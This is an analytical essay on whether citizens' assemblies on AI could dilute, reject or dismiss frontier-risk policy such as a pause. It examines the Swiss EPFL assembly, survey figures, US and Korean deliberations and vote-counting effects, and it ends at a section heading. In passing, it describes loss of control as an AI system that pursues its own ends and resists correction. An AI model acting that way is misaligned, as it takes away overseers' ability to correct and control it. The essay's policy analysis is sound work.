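# Could citizens' assemblies on AI weaken the case for AI safety?

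## Citizens' assemblies on AI and why some safety advocates fear their results

A citizens' assembly is a group of residents who hear evidence on a public question, deliberate over several days and make recommendations. Organisers choose the members by stratified lottery, drawing people at random and then balancing the group to resemble the wider population in age, gender and similar respects. Assemblies are one type of mini-public, a category that also includes citizens' juries, citizens' panels and deliberative polls. The idea of leaving decisions to randomly chosen citizens goes back to ancient Athens. It has regained popularity since the 2010s, as Kyi, Gölz and colleagues note in *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026). Irish assemblies have considered same-sex marriage and abortion, and a French one considered climate policy.

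Organisers have recently begun to hold citizens' assemblies on artificial intelligence. In Switzerland, 40 citizens drew up 20 proposals in four days, according to EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne. Some of the people who most want governments to prepare for an AI catastrophe support these assemblies. But a randomly chosen group might spend its time on jobs, privacy and deepfakes, or reject the measures these advocates want, and their opponents could then cite the result as the public's verdict.

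### From the lottery to the official response

The process starts with a remit, which is the question the assembly must answer and any limits on what it may recommend. The remit comes from a sponsor, meaning whoever commissions or pays for the assembly, as distinct from those who run it or give evidence to it. A remit can settle a good deal in advance. *Citizens' assemblies*, an explainer from the London think tank the Institute for Government, includes the case of Climate Assembly UK, which six select committees of the UK Parliament sponsored in 2020. The committees asked how the country could reach net zero emissions by 2050. That target was already law, and members were not asked whether to keep it.

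Organisers then select the members by lottery. They invite people at random, and from those who opt in they choose a smaller group, usually of 50 to 150, that matches the population on age, gender, ethnicity, socio-economic status and sometimes place of residence. This demographic matching does not guarantee that the members' opinions about AI match the country's, and people interested in technology may be more likely to opt in.

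In the learning phase, experts, interest groups and campaigners give presentations and answer members' questions. An advisory group drawn from several sides of the debate often helps choose the topics and materials, so that members get accurate and balanced information. These choices matter a lot when the subject is unfamiliar, because a member who never hears how people might lose control of an AI system is unlikely to write a recommendation about it.

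The members then deliberate in small groups and in full sessions. Professional facilitators, independent of the sponsor, help them test their ideas on one another and weigh the drawbacks of each option. The members then decide what to recommend, often by voting. In 2018, for example, an assembly on social care in England voted on principles for funding it. The final report can include both proposals that passed narrowly and proposals that nearly everyone backed, so a careful reader also checks the vote shares.

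The report then goes to the sponsor, policymakers or the public. Its recommendations are normally only advisory. Ireland has one of the more formal procedures. A dedicated parliamentary committee considers the recommendations and reports to the government, which may refuse them but must explain any refusal and set a timetable for those it accepts.

The Institute for Government counted 89 citizens' assemblies and 231 citizens' juries in an OECD database of such exercises since 1986. The average assembly had 85 members, met on nine days over 17 weeks and cost about £758,000. The average jury had 46 members, met on five days and cost about £84,000. Only some organisers reported costs, so both cost averages come from a smaller sample. Events called "citizens' assemblies" vary a great deal in size, and the Swiss one was closer to a typical jury.

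A deliberative poll instead produces a measured change in opinion. Researchers survey a sample of people before and after they read briefings, discuss the issues and question experts, and often survey a control group that does none of this. *Can democracy be improved with random selection*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that support for reaching net zero rose 23 points in a 2021 deliberative poll on climate and energy in the United States. The Forum is a discussion site for a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many people concerned about AI risk write there. The difference in method matters to them because a poll's researchers decide whether to ask every participant about human extinction, while the members of an assembly with a broad remit can leave the subject out.

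### Why people worried about frontier risk want assemblies

Frontier risk is the risk that the most capable AI systems cause a catastrophe because people misuse them or lose control of them. Extinction risk is the part of frontier risk in which humanity dies out. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told the campaign group PauseAI in February 2026 that "we are on a trajectory towards a loss of control" (PauseAI 2026, press release). The group calls for a pause, which is a halt to training or releasing more capable systems, either for a time or until developers meet certain conditions. PauseAI wants the pause to be global and to last until people know how to build powerful AI safely. A slowdown would limit the pace of the work without stopping it.

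Governments have not adopted a pause, and the companies that build frontier systems have money and lobbyists. Part of the appeal of choosing assembly members by lottery is that lobbyists have little leverage over them. Claudia Chwalisz, a prominent promoter of assemblies, says in the Denizen podcast episode *Citizen's Assemblies with Claudia Chwalisz* that members have no campaign to finance and no re-election to think about. In *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, a co-director of Missions Publiques, a French organisation that runs citizen deliberations, applies the idea to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most mental work). He argues that random selection "shields against capture", and he imagines parallel juries for safety review, the economic transition, rights and global commons. A jury dedicated to safety would be much less likely to avoid frontier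 risk than a single assembly on "AI and society".

Whether to take a small chance of an enormous loss is partly a question of values, and technical experts have no special authority over how much danger other people should accept. In *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (2026), another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Xiyue argues that assemblies are very well suited to judging what a society values and how much risk it will bear for those values. Xiyue would leave diagnosing technical incidents to specialists, who can work fast and handle sensitive information.

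The strongest example of trust in assemblies is *Hold an urgent Citizens’ Assembly on AI and enact its recommendations*, a petition that a member of the public started on the UK Parliament's website in 2025. It asked for a national assembly and would have required the government to enact all of its recommendations. The petitioner feared the loss of millions of jobs and cited a warning from Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of modern AI, of a 10% to 20% chance that AI leads to human extinction within 30 years. Had ministers agreed to the petition and the assembly made recommendations only about jobs, they would have had to act on jobs but not on extinction. The petition had 85 signatures when it closed on 24 September 2025, according to Parallel Parliament, a website that tracks business at Westminster. It needed 10,000 to get a government response.

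More people turned out on 28 February 2026, when over 300 marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta. PauseAI's British branch organised the march with several other groups, including Pull the Plug, which campaigns against the harms of existing AI products. Pull the Plug wants legally binding assemblies to decide how AI should develop, according to Transformer's report *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. Two days after the march, MLex, a regulatory news service, reported that the coalition had asked the government for binding assemblies and "a global pause on frontier research". These demands could conflict, because a binding assembly could vote against a pause.

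PauseAI UK considered the day a success. In *One year of PauseAI UK*, the group describes it as bringing together AI ethics and AI safety campaigners, who have a history of opposing each other. Transformer's reporter heard a great deal about data centres and water use, and met picture-book illustrators who were angry that AI companies scrape their work, while PauseAI's leaders spoke of existential risk. Afterwards the marchers held a discussion modelled on a citizens' assembly. They had chosen to attend, so their discussion doesn't show what randomly selected participants would conclude. Even so, an advocate of a pause could have left with the sense that frontier risk quickly becomes one grievance among many.

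Interest in assemblies extends beyond people who worry about catastrophe. After a University of Edinburgh event on how Britain builds, funds and scrutinises AI, the Edinburgh Futures Institute reported a recommendation that the UK government set up a standing citizens' assembly on AI and society.

### A warning from Paris

The largest plan so far comes from the Global Coalition for Inclusive AI Governance, which Missions Publiques and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab launched at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. In *A Coalition for Inclusive AI*, Missions Publiques described a first cycle that would combine citizens' assemblies in many countries with deliberative polling and reach more than 10,000 people in over 100 countries. The governments of France, Switzerland and the United Kingdom gave their support, as did more than 80 companies and civil society groups.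 About 70 students had already taken part in a pilot that the École normale supérieure in Paris ran with Yale University. Two members of Missions Publiques wrote in Democracy Without Borders' *Coalition launched at AI Summit to advance citizens’ perspectives* that the cycle would run through 2025 and 2026, and that they wanted "real influence over decisions".

Camille B., a community organiser in Paris with a background in cognitive science, noticed that ambition and posted an announcement of the plan on the Effective Altruism Forum the same month. Camille B. had looked through the pilot's programme and list of speakers and found only vague, allusive references to safety. Camille B. wrote that most people outside a few countries had heard little about AI safety, and therefore expected most of the assemblies, except those in the United States and Britain, to dilute the subject so heavily that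 it would go unnoticed.

Camille B. did not expect the assemblies to win strong commitments from governments, but thought their results could raise or lower the standing of AI safety among politicians, who would look at them to see what citizens cared about. The lasting damage would be a belief that the public had already considered the matter. Camille B. illustrated this by imagining a world climate assembly in the early 1970s.

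The post is a quick sketch by Camille B., who disclaimed any expertise in AI safety. From personal experience, Camille B. reported that assembly members discuss safety, and even extinction, perfectly well once somebody brings them up. Camille B. saw a danger that nobody would, and therefore advised getting involved. The post drew one question from a reader, about where and when the assemblies would take place, and nobody challenged or developed its argument. Camille B. replied that the coalition had set no dates, though a credible source had mentioned June.

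### Dilution, rejection and dismissal

Camille B. had one kind of bad result in mind, but an advocate of frontier-risk policy could fear two others. They need separate names because they differ in what the assembly members have decided. The sample recommendations below are invented.

Dilution happens when an assembly leaves frontier risk out of its recommendations, or places it far down the list, without having rejected it. A typical recommendation might read: "The government should audit AI hiring tools for bias, retrain workers who lose their jobs to automation, and require labels on AI-generated images." This doesn't conflict with a policy on frontier risk. A reader can't tell from the text alone whether the members heard about frontier risk and preferred other subjects, ran out of time, or never heard about it.

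An assembly rejects a frontier-risk policy, such as a pause, when it considers the policy and votes against it. An example is "The government should not seek a halt to the training of more capable AI systems, because other countries would carry on without us." Members who vote this way have not necessarily decided that the danger is small. They could vote down a pause and still ask for a slowdown, licences or compulsory safety tests, because they take the danger seriously but think a halt is unworkable.

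An assembly dismisses extinction risk when it says that the risk is unreal or does not deserve attention. It might say, for example, "Warnings that AI could wipe out humanity are science fiction, and the government should spend no public money on them." Dismissal has wider effects than a vote against one policy because it removes the reason for a whole group of policies. It also requires a different sort of judgement. Xiyue would have an assembly decide questions such as whether a country should accept a given risk in exchange for given benefits. But whether the risk exists is largely a technical question, which members can settle only by deciding which experts to believe.

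### The argument in premises

Put together, the fears make up an argument with five premises.

1. Left to rank issues for itself, an assembly will put others above frontier risk.
2. That ranking costs frontier-risk policy something.
3. Asked directly, an assembly may reject a pause or dismiss extinction risk.
4. Opponents would cite such a result, and it would move decisions.
5. Sponsorship by safety advocates makes this worse.

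The conclusion is that safety advocates should not champion or sponsor citizens' assemblies on AI.

Premises 1 and 2 deal with dilution. Premise 1 rests on the idea that people think of harms they have met or can picture, such as a faked video, a lost job or a leaked medical record, before a catastrophe that has not happened. It applies only to assemblies that are free to set their own priorities, and not to those whose remit names frontier risk. The argument also needs Premise 2, because a low ranking harms frontier-risk policy only if governments use the ranking to allocate something scarce, such as a minister's attention, a regulator's budget or parliamentary time. If governments can act on bias and on catastrophe together, or if rules that citizens want for other reasons also make frontier systems safer, then an assembly could rank frontier risk last and do little harm to frontier-risk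 policy.

Premise 3 covers the case in which the remit explicitly includes the question. Members might rely on the government officials and mainstream experts they hear from, many of whom want development to continue under more rules. They might also fear that China would overtake a country that stopped, or find the arguments that AI could cause human extinction too speculative to act on. The word "may" makes the premise easy to accept but rather weak, since almost any outcome is possible. Advocates need to know how likely each answer is and whether the wording of the question changes that likelihood.

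Premise 4 claims both that people would cite an assembly's results and that doing so would influence decisions. Ministers who would prefer not to regulate, companies with products to release and commentators who think the fears overblown would all find it useful to say that ordinary people had studied the evidence and were not alarmed. Influence is harder to establish, because politicians often quote a finding to support what they had already decided. Dilution could feed the same rhetoric, since an opponent can point to a list that omits extinction and claim that the assembly dismissed the risk.

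Sponsoring an assembly (premise 5) could hurt safety advocates whichever way its members voted. If the members rejected a pause, opponents could say that even the advocates' own assembly had refused them. If the members backed one, opponents could say that the advocates had bought the answer. Neither criticism would apply in quite the same form if a government sponsored the same assembly.

The conclusion covers both championing an assembly, which means calling for it in public, and sponsoring one, which means commissioning or paying for it. These expose advocates to different risks, and premise 5 applies only to sponsoring. An advocate might accept the first four premises and still campaign for a government-funded assembly if the chance of a favourable result seemed worth the risk of a bad one. The argument also assumes that advocates can influence whether assemblies on AI happen, but Missions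 Publiques and Stanford had the backing of three governments before Camille B. began writing.

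## What assemblies on AI have recommended, and where frontier risk ranked

If premise 1 is true, an assembly free to set its own priorities will put other subjects above frontier risk. A fair test needs members who could have chosen frontier risk, but most deliberations on AI so far have limited participants to narrower subjects, such as wearable devices or the electricity supply. The best test is the assembly that EPFL held in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025, because its members chose their own issues. EPFL had also surveyed several hundred residents beforehand, so residents' worries can be compared with the assembly's recommendations.

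### What residents worried about before the assembly

EPFL used the same letter to conduct its survey and recruit for its assembly, writing to 7,000 randomly chosen addresses supplied by Switzerland's Federal Statistical Office. The letter asked each person to fill in a short questionnaire about AI and to say whether they would spend four days discussing it. According to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), 734 people replied, about one in ten, and 177 of them offered to attend. The organisers thought the technical subject had put off some people who felt they knew too little, so the respondents may be more interested in AI than those who didn't reply.

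EPFL drew the 40 members from these volunteers, weighting each person's chance of selection so that the assembly would be close to the population in age, sex and education. It also tried to balance political views, but it did not select on opinions about AI. The draw corrected some of the skew among the volunteers. People with a university-level education made up 44% of respondents, 49% of volunteers and 37.5% of the assembly.

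Respondents to the questionnaire rated their concern about six possible problems with AI. Hacking and other malicious uses ranked highest, with 81% very or extremely concerned, followed by deepfakes and disinformation at 77% and loss of privacy at 65%. The risk that AI systems may become too powerful or uncontrollable ranked fourth at 63%, ahead of job losses at 59% and biased or unfair decisions at 50%.

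The survey doesn't isolate frontier risk. Respondents could have read "too powerful or uncontrollable" to mean a system that escapes its makers, a technology that governments can't regulate, or companies with too much influence. Frontier risk also includes catastrophic misuse, but the survey's item on malicious use could cover anything from a stolen password to an attack on a power grid. Still, the survey indicates that people who had heard no witnesses were already uneasy about losing control of AI, and that slightly more of them were uneasy about that than about jobs.

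Respondents could say they were extremely concerned about all six problems, but a separate question let them pick only up to two of six priorities for Swiss AI policy. EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master*, an article about the results, reports that 40% of respondents picked preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI. The final report gives 21.3% for the same priority because it counts shares of all the choices made. Data protection took 36.4% of the choices and, according to the article, was picked by 68% of respondents. That implies about 1.87 choices per respondent, and multiplying 21.3% by 1.87 gives the article's 40%. The same multiplication gives estimates for the three priorities that the article leaves out.

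| Priority for Swiss AI policy | Share of choices | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy and personal data | 36.4% | 68% |
| Ethical guidelines and transparency | 21.8% | 41% |
| Preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI | 21.3% | 40% |
| Preventing unemployment, supporting workers | 9.1% | about 17% |
| Economic considerations | 6.2% | about 12% |
| Equitable access | 5.2% | about 10% |

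These figures fit premise 1 poorly. If people always put harms they can picture ahead of harms they can't, they should have chosen unemployment far more often than uncontrolled AI, but they chose it less than half as often. Privacy came first, as the premise would suggest. But from this table alone, an advocate of frontier-risk policy would probably not have worried much about the coming assembly.

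The executive summary of EPFL's report gives the percentages for malicious use, deepfakes, privacy and job losses, but omits the 63% that falls between the last two. EPFL's article omits it too, although it mentions the 40% further down. Nothing suggests that EPFL meant to hide the figure, which has its own sentence in the body of the report. But officials often read only the summary, so a concern can also get less attention because an editor left it out.

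### From eight clusters to five issues

The assembly met over two weekends at the EPFL AI Center. Demoscan, a Swiss association that specialises in deliberation by lottery, designed the process and ran it with researchers from the University of Geneva.

The assembly members did most of their learning on the first two days. Marcel Salathé, an EPFL professor who co-directs the AI Center, opened with an introduction to AI that covered its history, how it works, the data, computing power and energy it needs, open models and Swiss initiatives. Two members of the lower house of the Swiss parliament, Isabelle Chappuis of the Centre party and Gerhard Andrey of the Greens, then talked with the assembly members about digital sovereignty, governance, data security and regulation. On the second morning, Salathé and Olga Baranova of CH++, a group that promotes technological competence in Swiss public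 life, spoke about the transition that AI is bringing about.

These are the only witnesses EPFL AI Center names, and the topics it lists for them don't include loss of control or catastrophic misuse. Those subjects may still have come up, since members put questions to the speakers and a talk on regulation could easily have touched on them. But EPFL doesn't mention any speaker brought in to explain how people might lose control of an AI system, or any brought in to argue that they won't.

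The members spent the rest of the second day in workshops, naming the issues they cared about, and then took a preference vote in full session. By the evening they had eight clusters of issues. On the third day they worked in groups to decide which five mattered most and write down why. Groups could propose merging overlapping issues, and the full assembly accepted some of these proposals. It also dropped one issue as a separate theme but allowed parts of it to be included under others. EPFL does not say which issue was dropped or list the original eight.

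That gap matters for premise 1. If the members dropped loss of control, they considered it and ranked it below five other things. If it was never among the eight clusters, the ranking happened earlier and less deliberately. The members may also have merged it into a broader heading that kept some of its content but not its name.

### The 20 proposals

The members addressed some proposals to society and others to policymakers. On the role of the state, they asked for a national AI strategy and a new federal office for AI and new technologies to carry it out in line with human rights and Swiss values, including neutrality and diplomacy. They wanted citizens to help check that the strategy was working, possibly through further assemblies. They also wanted more research on the technological, social and ethical aspects of AI, with lasting funding.

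Their issue on access and education covered both training in responsible use and worries about dependence on AI. The members asked for awareness campaigns and pools of experts, and also for more money for sports clubs, scouts, theatre and dance, so that people would keep meeting in person. Such funding is not usually part of AI policy, which suggests that the members were not simply repeating what the experts had told them.

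On work, the members wanted a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. They also proposed that professional umbrella organisations and unions set aside money for retraining, and that the government adapt unemployment insurance. On traceability, they designed a label for things made by humans, possibly called "Swiss valid ®", and asked for stronger copyright, including an author's right to refuse to let AI use their work. Under responsible practices, they called for legislation, an independent body to audit compliance with ethical criteria, a federal task force on cybercrime, and courses from childhood onwards on data protection and scams.

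Some of these bodies could in principle deal with frontier risk, but the members did not ask for that. A federal AI office could monitor the most capable systems, and a task force on cybercrime would face some of the attackers who might one day use AI to do much greater harm. The Swiss result is a clear case of dilution, because none of the members' proposals calls for or rejects a pause, a slowdown, licences for frontier developers or safety tests of the most capable models.

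The list of issues did not follow the order of the survey priorities, however. If the 40 members had resembled the survey respondents, about 16 would have arrived with uncontrolled AI among their top two priorities, and about seven with unemployment. Yet work got its own issue, while loss of control and privacy did not, even though privacy ranked first in the survey by a clear margin. Privacy appears mainly as data protection under responsible practices. Copyright and the labelling of human work, which were not among the survey's priorities, made up a whole issue.

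One plausible reason is that members had to end with proposals, and some worries are much easier to turn into proposals than others. Most adults know what retraining and unemployment insurance are and who pays for them, and they could suggest a change in an afternoon. Few could say what a Swiss ministry should do about an uncontrollable AI system built in California, especially if no witness had offered them options. Nobody has tested this explanation on the Swiss members, but it would account for the strong showing of work and labelling, which premise 1 alone would not.

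### The preamble

The general message at the front of the report does keep the concern about control, and it ends with the slogan "AI, good servant, bad master". In it, the members say they do not support AI making decisions in their place, and they call for limits on the autonomous decision-making capacity of AI systems and for "a relationship of control rather than dependence". They also describe AI as developing "perhaps too rapidly for the pace of politics" and urge the authorities to act without delay.

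The EPFL AI Center used the slogan as the headline of its article. Its web page for the assembly, *Citizen's Assembly on AI*, describes the proposals as centred on privacy protection, transparency and "meaningful human control". A casual reader could conclude that control was one of the assembly's main demands.

The preamble has a different status from the proposals. The organisers based it on remarks that members made spontaneously at the end, after groups had drafted key messages on the first day. The members discussed the proposals in full session, voted to settle some of them, and approved the final wording as it changed on a large screen. More importantly, the preamble gives nobody a task. The proposals on work name a levy and who would pay it, but the preamble's call to limit AI's autonomy comes with no law, agency or budget.

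In the preamble, the members feared that people would hand over their decisions to AI and become dependent on it, which can happen with an obedient system. Researchers who worry about loss of control usually mean a system that pursues its own ends and resists correction, so the preamble is not quite a statement about frontier risk. The two fears overlap, since a society that has delegated most of its decisions would find it harder to take them back, and a limit on autonomous decision-making might help with both. An advocate could fairly cite the preamble as evidence that ordinary people want humans in charge, but not as evidence that the members had considered human extinction.

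### Research money for the host

One proposal to policymakers is for sustainable funding of AI research and development. Its examples of possible recipients are EPFL, ETH Zurich, other universities, and Apertus, an open language model that Swiss public institutions built. The EPFL AI Center hosted the assembly, co-funded it with the foundation Stiftung Mercator Schweiz, and supplied its main expert.

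One innocent explanation is that people already trusted universities. In the survey, taken before any of the members arrived, 57% of respondents said they highly trusted universities and research institutes to develop AI responsibly, against 10% for technology companies. People with those views would naturally want to fund universities. The 39 members who filled in the exit questionnaire also rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11 on average, and they left with a somewhat more favourable view of AI.

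But members can see a process as neutral and still be influenced by its choice of subjects. Salathé's opening talk covered open models and Swiss initiatives, and the recommendations then named a Swiss open model, Apertus. This doesn't show that the talk caused the proposal, since some members may well have known about Apertus already, but it is what one would expect if members tend to recommend things a trusted speaker has described to them. EPFL doesn't mention a comparable speaker on frontier risk.

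### An open question about AI safety in 2023

An older American exercise also let participants raise whatever they liked. In June 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit group working on public input into technology, asked 1,000 people to complete a sentence about what they wanted to ensure in "making AI safe for the public". The sample matched the US population on age, gender, income and region. OpenAI agreed in advance to consider and respond to the findings. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) calls the exercise an alignment assembly, but it was closer to an interactive survey, because participants did not hear witnesses and only six of them met to discuss the subject with OpenAI.

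The website showed each participant two completed sentences at a time and asked which they preferred. Participants could also add their own. After moderation there were 136 statements, 92 written by the organisers and 44 by participants. Software scored each one by its wins and losses. Participants had written all five of the highest-scoring statements. The top one, with 67 points, was a demand that people fully understand what AI systems are and how they work, because "over reliance on something they don't understand is a huge concern". A call for sufficient regulation came second with 66. The lowest-scoring statement was a proposal to get rid of regulations and let AI run wild.

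When the organisers sorted the statements into 15 categories, the three most popular were oversight, understanding and governance, which all concern how society handles risks in general. Among the specific kinds of risk, misuse ranked highest, a category that included disinformation, hate speech and help with violence. Job losses and bias did not dominate, although premise 1 might suggest they would. Participants preferred broad statements about good rules to statements about particular harms, perhaps because broad statements are easier to agree with when they appear next to narrow ones.

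Participants seem to have raised loss of control mostly as a worry about depending on AI, much as they did in Switzerland two years later. One person at the meeting with OpenAI feared that AI would come to make every decision better than people do, and that relying on it "will make us lose control over our life". The organisers reasonably discussed this comment under overreliance, but a reader searching the findings for frontier risk would probably miss it there.

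The exercise provides little evidence about support for a pause. Its organisers wanted to know which tests of language models to develop, so they removed statements they could not act on, giving the example "We(humankind) should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL." They might also have removed a call to halt training, since no test of a model's behaviour could satisfy it. The final ranking shows people's preferences only among the statements that the moderators approved.

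Belgium convened a panel on a similarly broad subject in 2024, during its presidency of the Council of the European Union. In *Une vision citoyenne sur l'intelligence artificielle au sein de l'Union européenne* (2024), the Belgian presidency sets out what the citizens wanted from AI in nine key messages, the first six of which deal with work, education, economic power, research, the environment, and deepfakes. In the heading on work, the citizens ask for AI that helps humans without replacing them. These topics overlap considerably with the Swiss list, although the headings alone can't show how much the citizens said about control within each one.

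### Remits that leave frontier risk out

Most other deliberations on AI could not have produced a recommendation on frontier risk because their remits did not cover it. For example, *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, which Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran in October 2025, considered only one state law, the Colorado AI Act. It was a deliberative poll of 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67.

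That law, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), protects consumers from "algorithmic discrimination", which it defines as the use of an AI system that leads to unlawful differential treatment of people because of characteristics such as age, colour or disability. It applies to predictive systems that help decide matters like who gets a job or a flat, so the Stanford participants discussed the workplace, healthcare, housing, consumer rights and companies' legal duties. Generative AI, the technology behind chatbots and most frontier systems, was not the focus. Even a complete change of mind on every proposal would not have shown how participants saw the danger of catastrophe.

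In November 2025 the same lab held an online deliberative poll on AI agents, systems that plan and act for their users. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that 503 people in the United States and India took part, and that the lab collaborated with Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) lists the guiding questions as how people should use agents and where users see the most value in them.

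This came closer to frontier risk than the Colorado deliberation did, since many researchers worry about systems that act without supervision. Participants were happy to leave repetitive and low-risk tasks to agents but were cautious about medical and financial ones. They became more open to the riskier uses with safeguards, such as having to approve an action before the agent completed it. They also wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent, and preferred that it ask about their cultural norms rather than guess.

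All of this concerns how a product should behave towards the person using it. The questions were based on the premise that companies would build agents and people would use them, so participants had little occasion to say whether anyone should build more capable ones. Academics and civil society groups, including the Collective Intelligence Project, had checked the briefing materials for balance and accuracy. Such checks are valuable, but they can only make a discussion fair within the scope set for it.

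By 2024, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all commissioned projects based on deliberative democracy (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024, *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects*). One of Meta's earlier forums, which Stanford lists beside Stanford CDDRL's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*, addressed the question "how should AI agents provide proactive, personalized experiences for users?" In 2026, Meta and Stanford turned to wearable devices, such as smart glasses. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *AI Wearables* reports two national polls on user controls and social expectations, with about 300 participants in the United States and 250 in India. The American poll's agenda covered data sharing and the roles of government and companies (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026).

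A local remit can be narrower still. *Deliberating the algorithmic future* (Pop Stefanija and Heyman, 2026) describes a jury of Brussels residents who considered whether and how an AI system should distribute electricity during power shortages. The organisers used speculative fiction and generative AI tools to help the residents imagine the consequences. Pop Stefanija and Heyman found that the jury let people draw on their own experience, but they criticise their method for limiting how residents could define the problem and for discouraging some ways of thinking about it. If residents found it hard to redefine a question about the power supply, they would have found it far harder to turn the conversation to human extinction.

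South Korea's Office for Government Policy Coordination chose AI as one of three topics for a new programme of public deliberation in 2026, according to Jeong (정) (2026), in *AI·상생·일자리…올해 '숙의공론화' 안건으로 선정*, a report for the Korean news site iNews24. The aim was to protect people's basic rights during the AI transition and spread the gains from AI evenly. Citizens and experts were to discuss income support and basic services, jobs, funding and redistribution, and access to AI for everyone. They were due to meet in September and October and submit a policy proposal in early November.

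The Korean organisers intended to cover risk, but the risk they named was polarisation, a widening gap between those who gain from AI and those who lose. A Korean citizen with strong views on loss of control would have had to raise them under a heading about income or jobs. Advocates looking for more Korean evidence would also need to check whether an assembly was about AI or only used it. *Supercooperation* (2026), the Cooperative AI Foundation's account of a workshop in Seoul, describes an assembly of 50 residents from one of the city's districts who deliberated on climate policy with the help of AI tools.

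The remits follow this pattern because sponsors ask about decisions they expect to make. Meta has to decide how its glasses handle data, and the Korean government has to decide how to share out money. Hardly any sponsors so far have had the power to decide whether frontier development should continue, or have wanted the public's advice on it. Dilution that comes from a remit is therefore evidence about the sponsor, not about what the public thinks.

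### Witnesses who do not raise it

A broad remit allows members to discuss frontier risk, but Camille B. feared that nobody would bring it up. The Swiss survey suggests that many members would already be worried about it, since 63% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI might become uncontrollable. They probably lacked the detail needed to turn that concern into a proposal. A member who wants a proposal on the subject has to explain how control could fail, which systems pose the danger, and what a government could require of their developers. Witnesses normally provide this information in the learning phase. Without it, a concerned member would struggle to draft a proposal, and a working group with a deadline tends to favour members who have one written.

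Frontier risk therefore depends more on witnesses raising it than employment does. Members who have heard nothing about AI and jobs can still draw on their own working lives and those of other members. Something similar is true of scams, deepfakes and children's use of chatbots. But personal experience helps very little in deciding whether a company should be allowed to train a system more capable than any that exists.

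The evidence for this is circumstantial. A proper test would give two assemblies the same remit but different witnesses, and compare their recommendations. No organiser appears to have run such a test with AI, so the Swiss members might have written the same 20 proposals even after hearing an excellent talk on loss of control.

### Votes that keep only the top few issues

The way an assembly counts votes can also leave out a concern that most of its members share. In this invented example, nine members rank their worries about AI as follows.

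| Members | Biggest worry | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, Ben, Chloé | Jobs | Privacy | Loss of control |
| David, Elif, Farid | Privacy | Deepfakes | Loss of control |
| Greta, Hugo, Ines | Deepfakes | Jobs | Schools |

The facilitators give each of the nine members two votes and announce that the assembly will work on the three most popular issues. Jobs, privacy and deepfakes get six votes each. Loss of control gets none, because no member ranks it first or second, and the assembly's report never mentions it. Yet six members rank it third, so it is in as many members' top three as jobs, privacy or deepfakes. With three votes each, the members would have produced a four-way tie at six votes and would have had to discuss which issue to leave out.

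Nobody in this assembly thinks loss of control is unimportant, but its count of zero is the same as it would be if no member had ever thought about the subject. Someone who saw only the published result could easily mistake it for indifference.

This effect can apply to any concern that many people rank second or third, not only frontier risk. In the Swiss survey, which let respondents choose at most two priorities, it was stronger for job losses than for uncontrolled AI. While 59% of respondents were very or extremely concerned about job losses, only about 17% made unemployment a priority. For uncontrolled AI, the figures were 63% and 40%. The comparison is rough because the two questions were worded differently, but the two-choice limit clearly did not eliminate concern about control. It is impossible to judge whether the later cut from eight clusters to five did, because EPFL has not published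 the members' votes.

Voting on each idea separately avoids the problem. In 2025 the French platform Make.org held an open online consultation on how AI could improve life in France while limiting the risks, with the ministry for AI among its partners. Nearly 34,000 people took part and submitted 1,025 proposals. Participants could agree or disagree with each proposal, so supporting one didn't limit their support for others. Make.org's *Comment l'IA peut-elle améliorer la vie des Français en limitant les risques ?* (2025) lists keeping human control and decision-making among the most popular ideas, with 85% agreement.

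The consultation also has weaknesses. Anyone could join, so the participants were not a random sample, and they did not deliberate. They could also agree with as many proposals as they liked, so the 85% shows that human control is popular, but not what people would give up for it. Premise 1 is about ranking, and a minister with one bill to bring before parliament still has to rank the options.

### Not asked, or asked and ranked low

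The argument depends heavily on which of these things happened. If nobody asked the members about frontier risk, its absence from their report can't count against it. This applies to the Stanford polls, the Brussels jury and the Korean plan. More deliberations on topics such as smart glasses would not change the support for premise 1.

The Swiss assembly is evidence for premise 1, because its members were free to choose loss of control as an issue and produced a list without it. But it was a single assembly of 40 people in one region of a small country, and the missing witness and the unpublished vote both allow other explanations. The survey that preceded it was the only representative exercise that plainly asked people to rank preventing uncontrolled AI against other priorities. Prevention came third out of six, with a share of the choices half a percentage point below second place. Premise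 1 therefore looks right about what an assembly with a broad remit is likely to write down, but doubtful as an account of what its members care about.

Readers can often work out why an assembly's recommendations leave out a subject. The remit shows whether members could discuss it, and the list of speakers shows whether anyone was there to explain it. The full list of issues, from before members cut it down, would usually show whether they raised the subject and then dropped it. Organisers publish that list less often than the final recommendations, and EPFL gives only the number of items on it.

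More assemblies with broad remits may follow. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to bring community assemblies and global deliberation into international AI governance, was still designing its community assemblies in September 2026. That month, in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) proposed a citizens' assembly with a narrower remit, which is to consider how fast frontier AI should advance. It would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both frontier laboratories and national governments. Its members could hardly overlook the pace of frontier AI, though they could still reject a pause.

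## Whether concern about bias, jobs and privacy displaces concern about frontier risk

The Swiss members left frontier risk out of their proposals. Under premise 2, that omission did some harm to frontier-risk policy. A list led by bias, jobs and privacy could draw public attention away from frontier risk, or use up the parliamentary time, money and staff that a frontier-risk policy would need. Its measures could also make frontier systems more dangerous or harder to control. Researchers have studied the effect on attention far more than the other two.

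### Attention and worry

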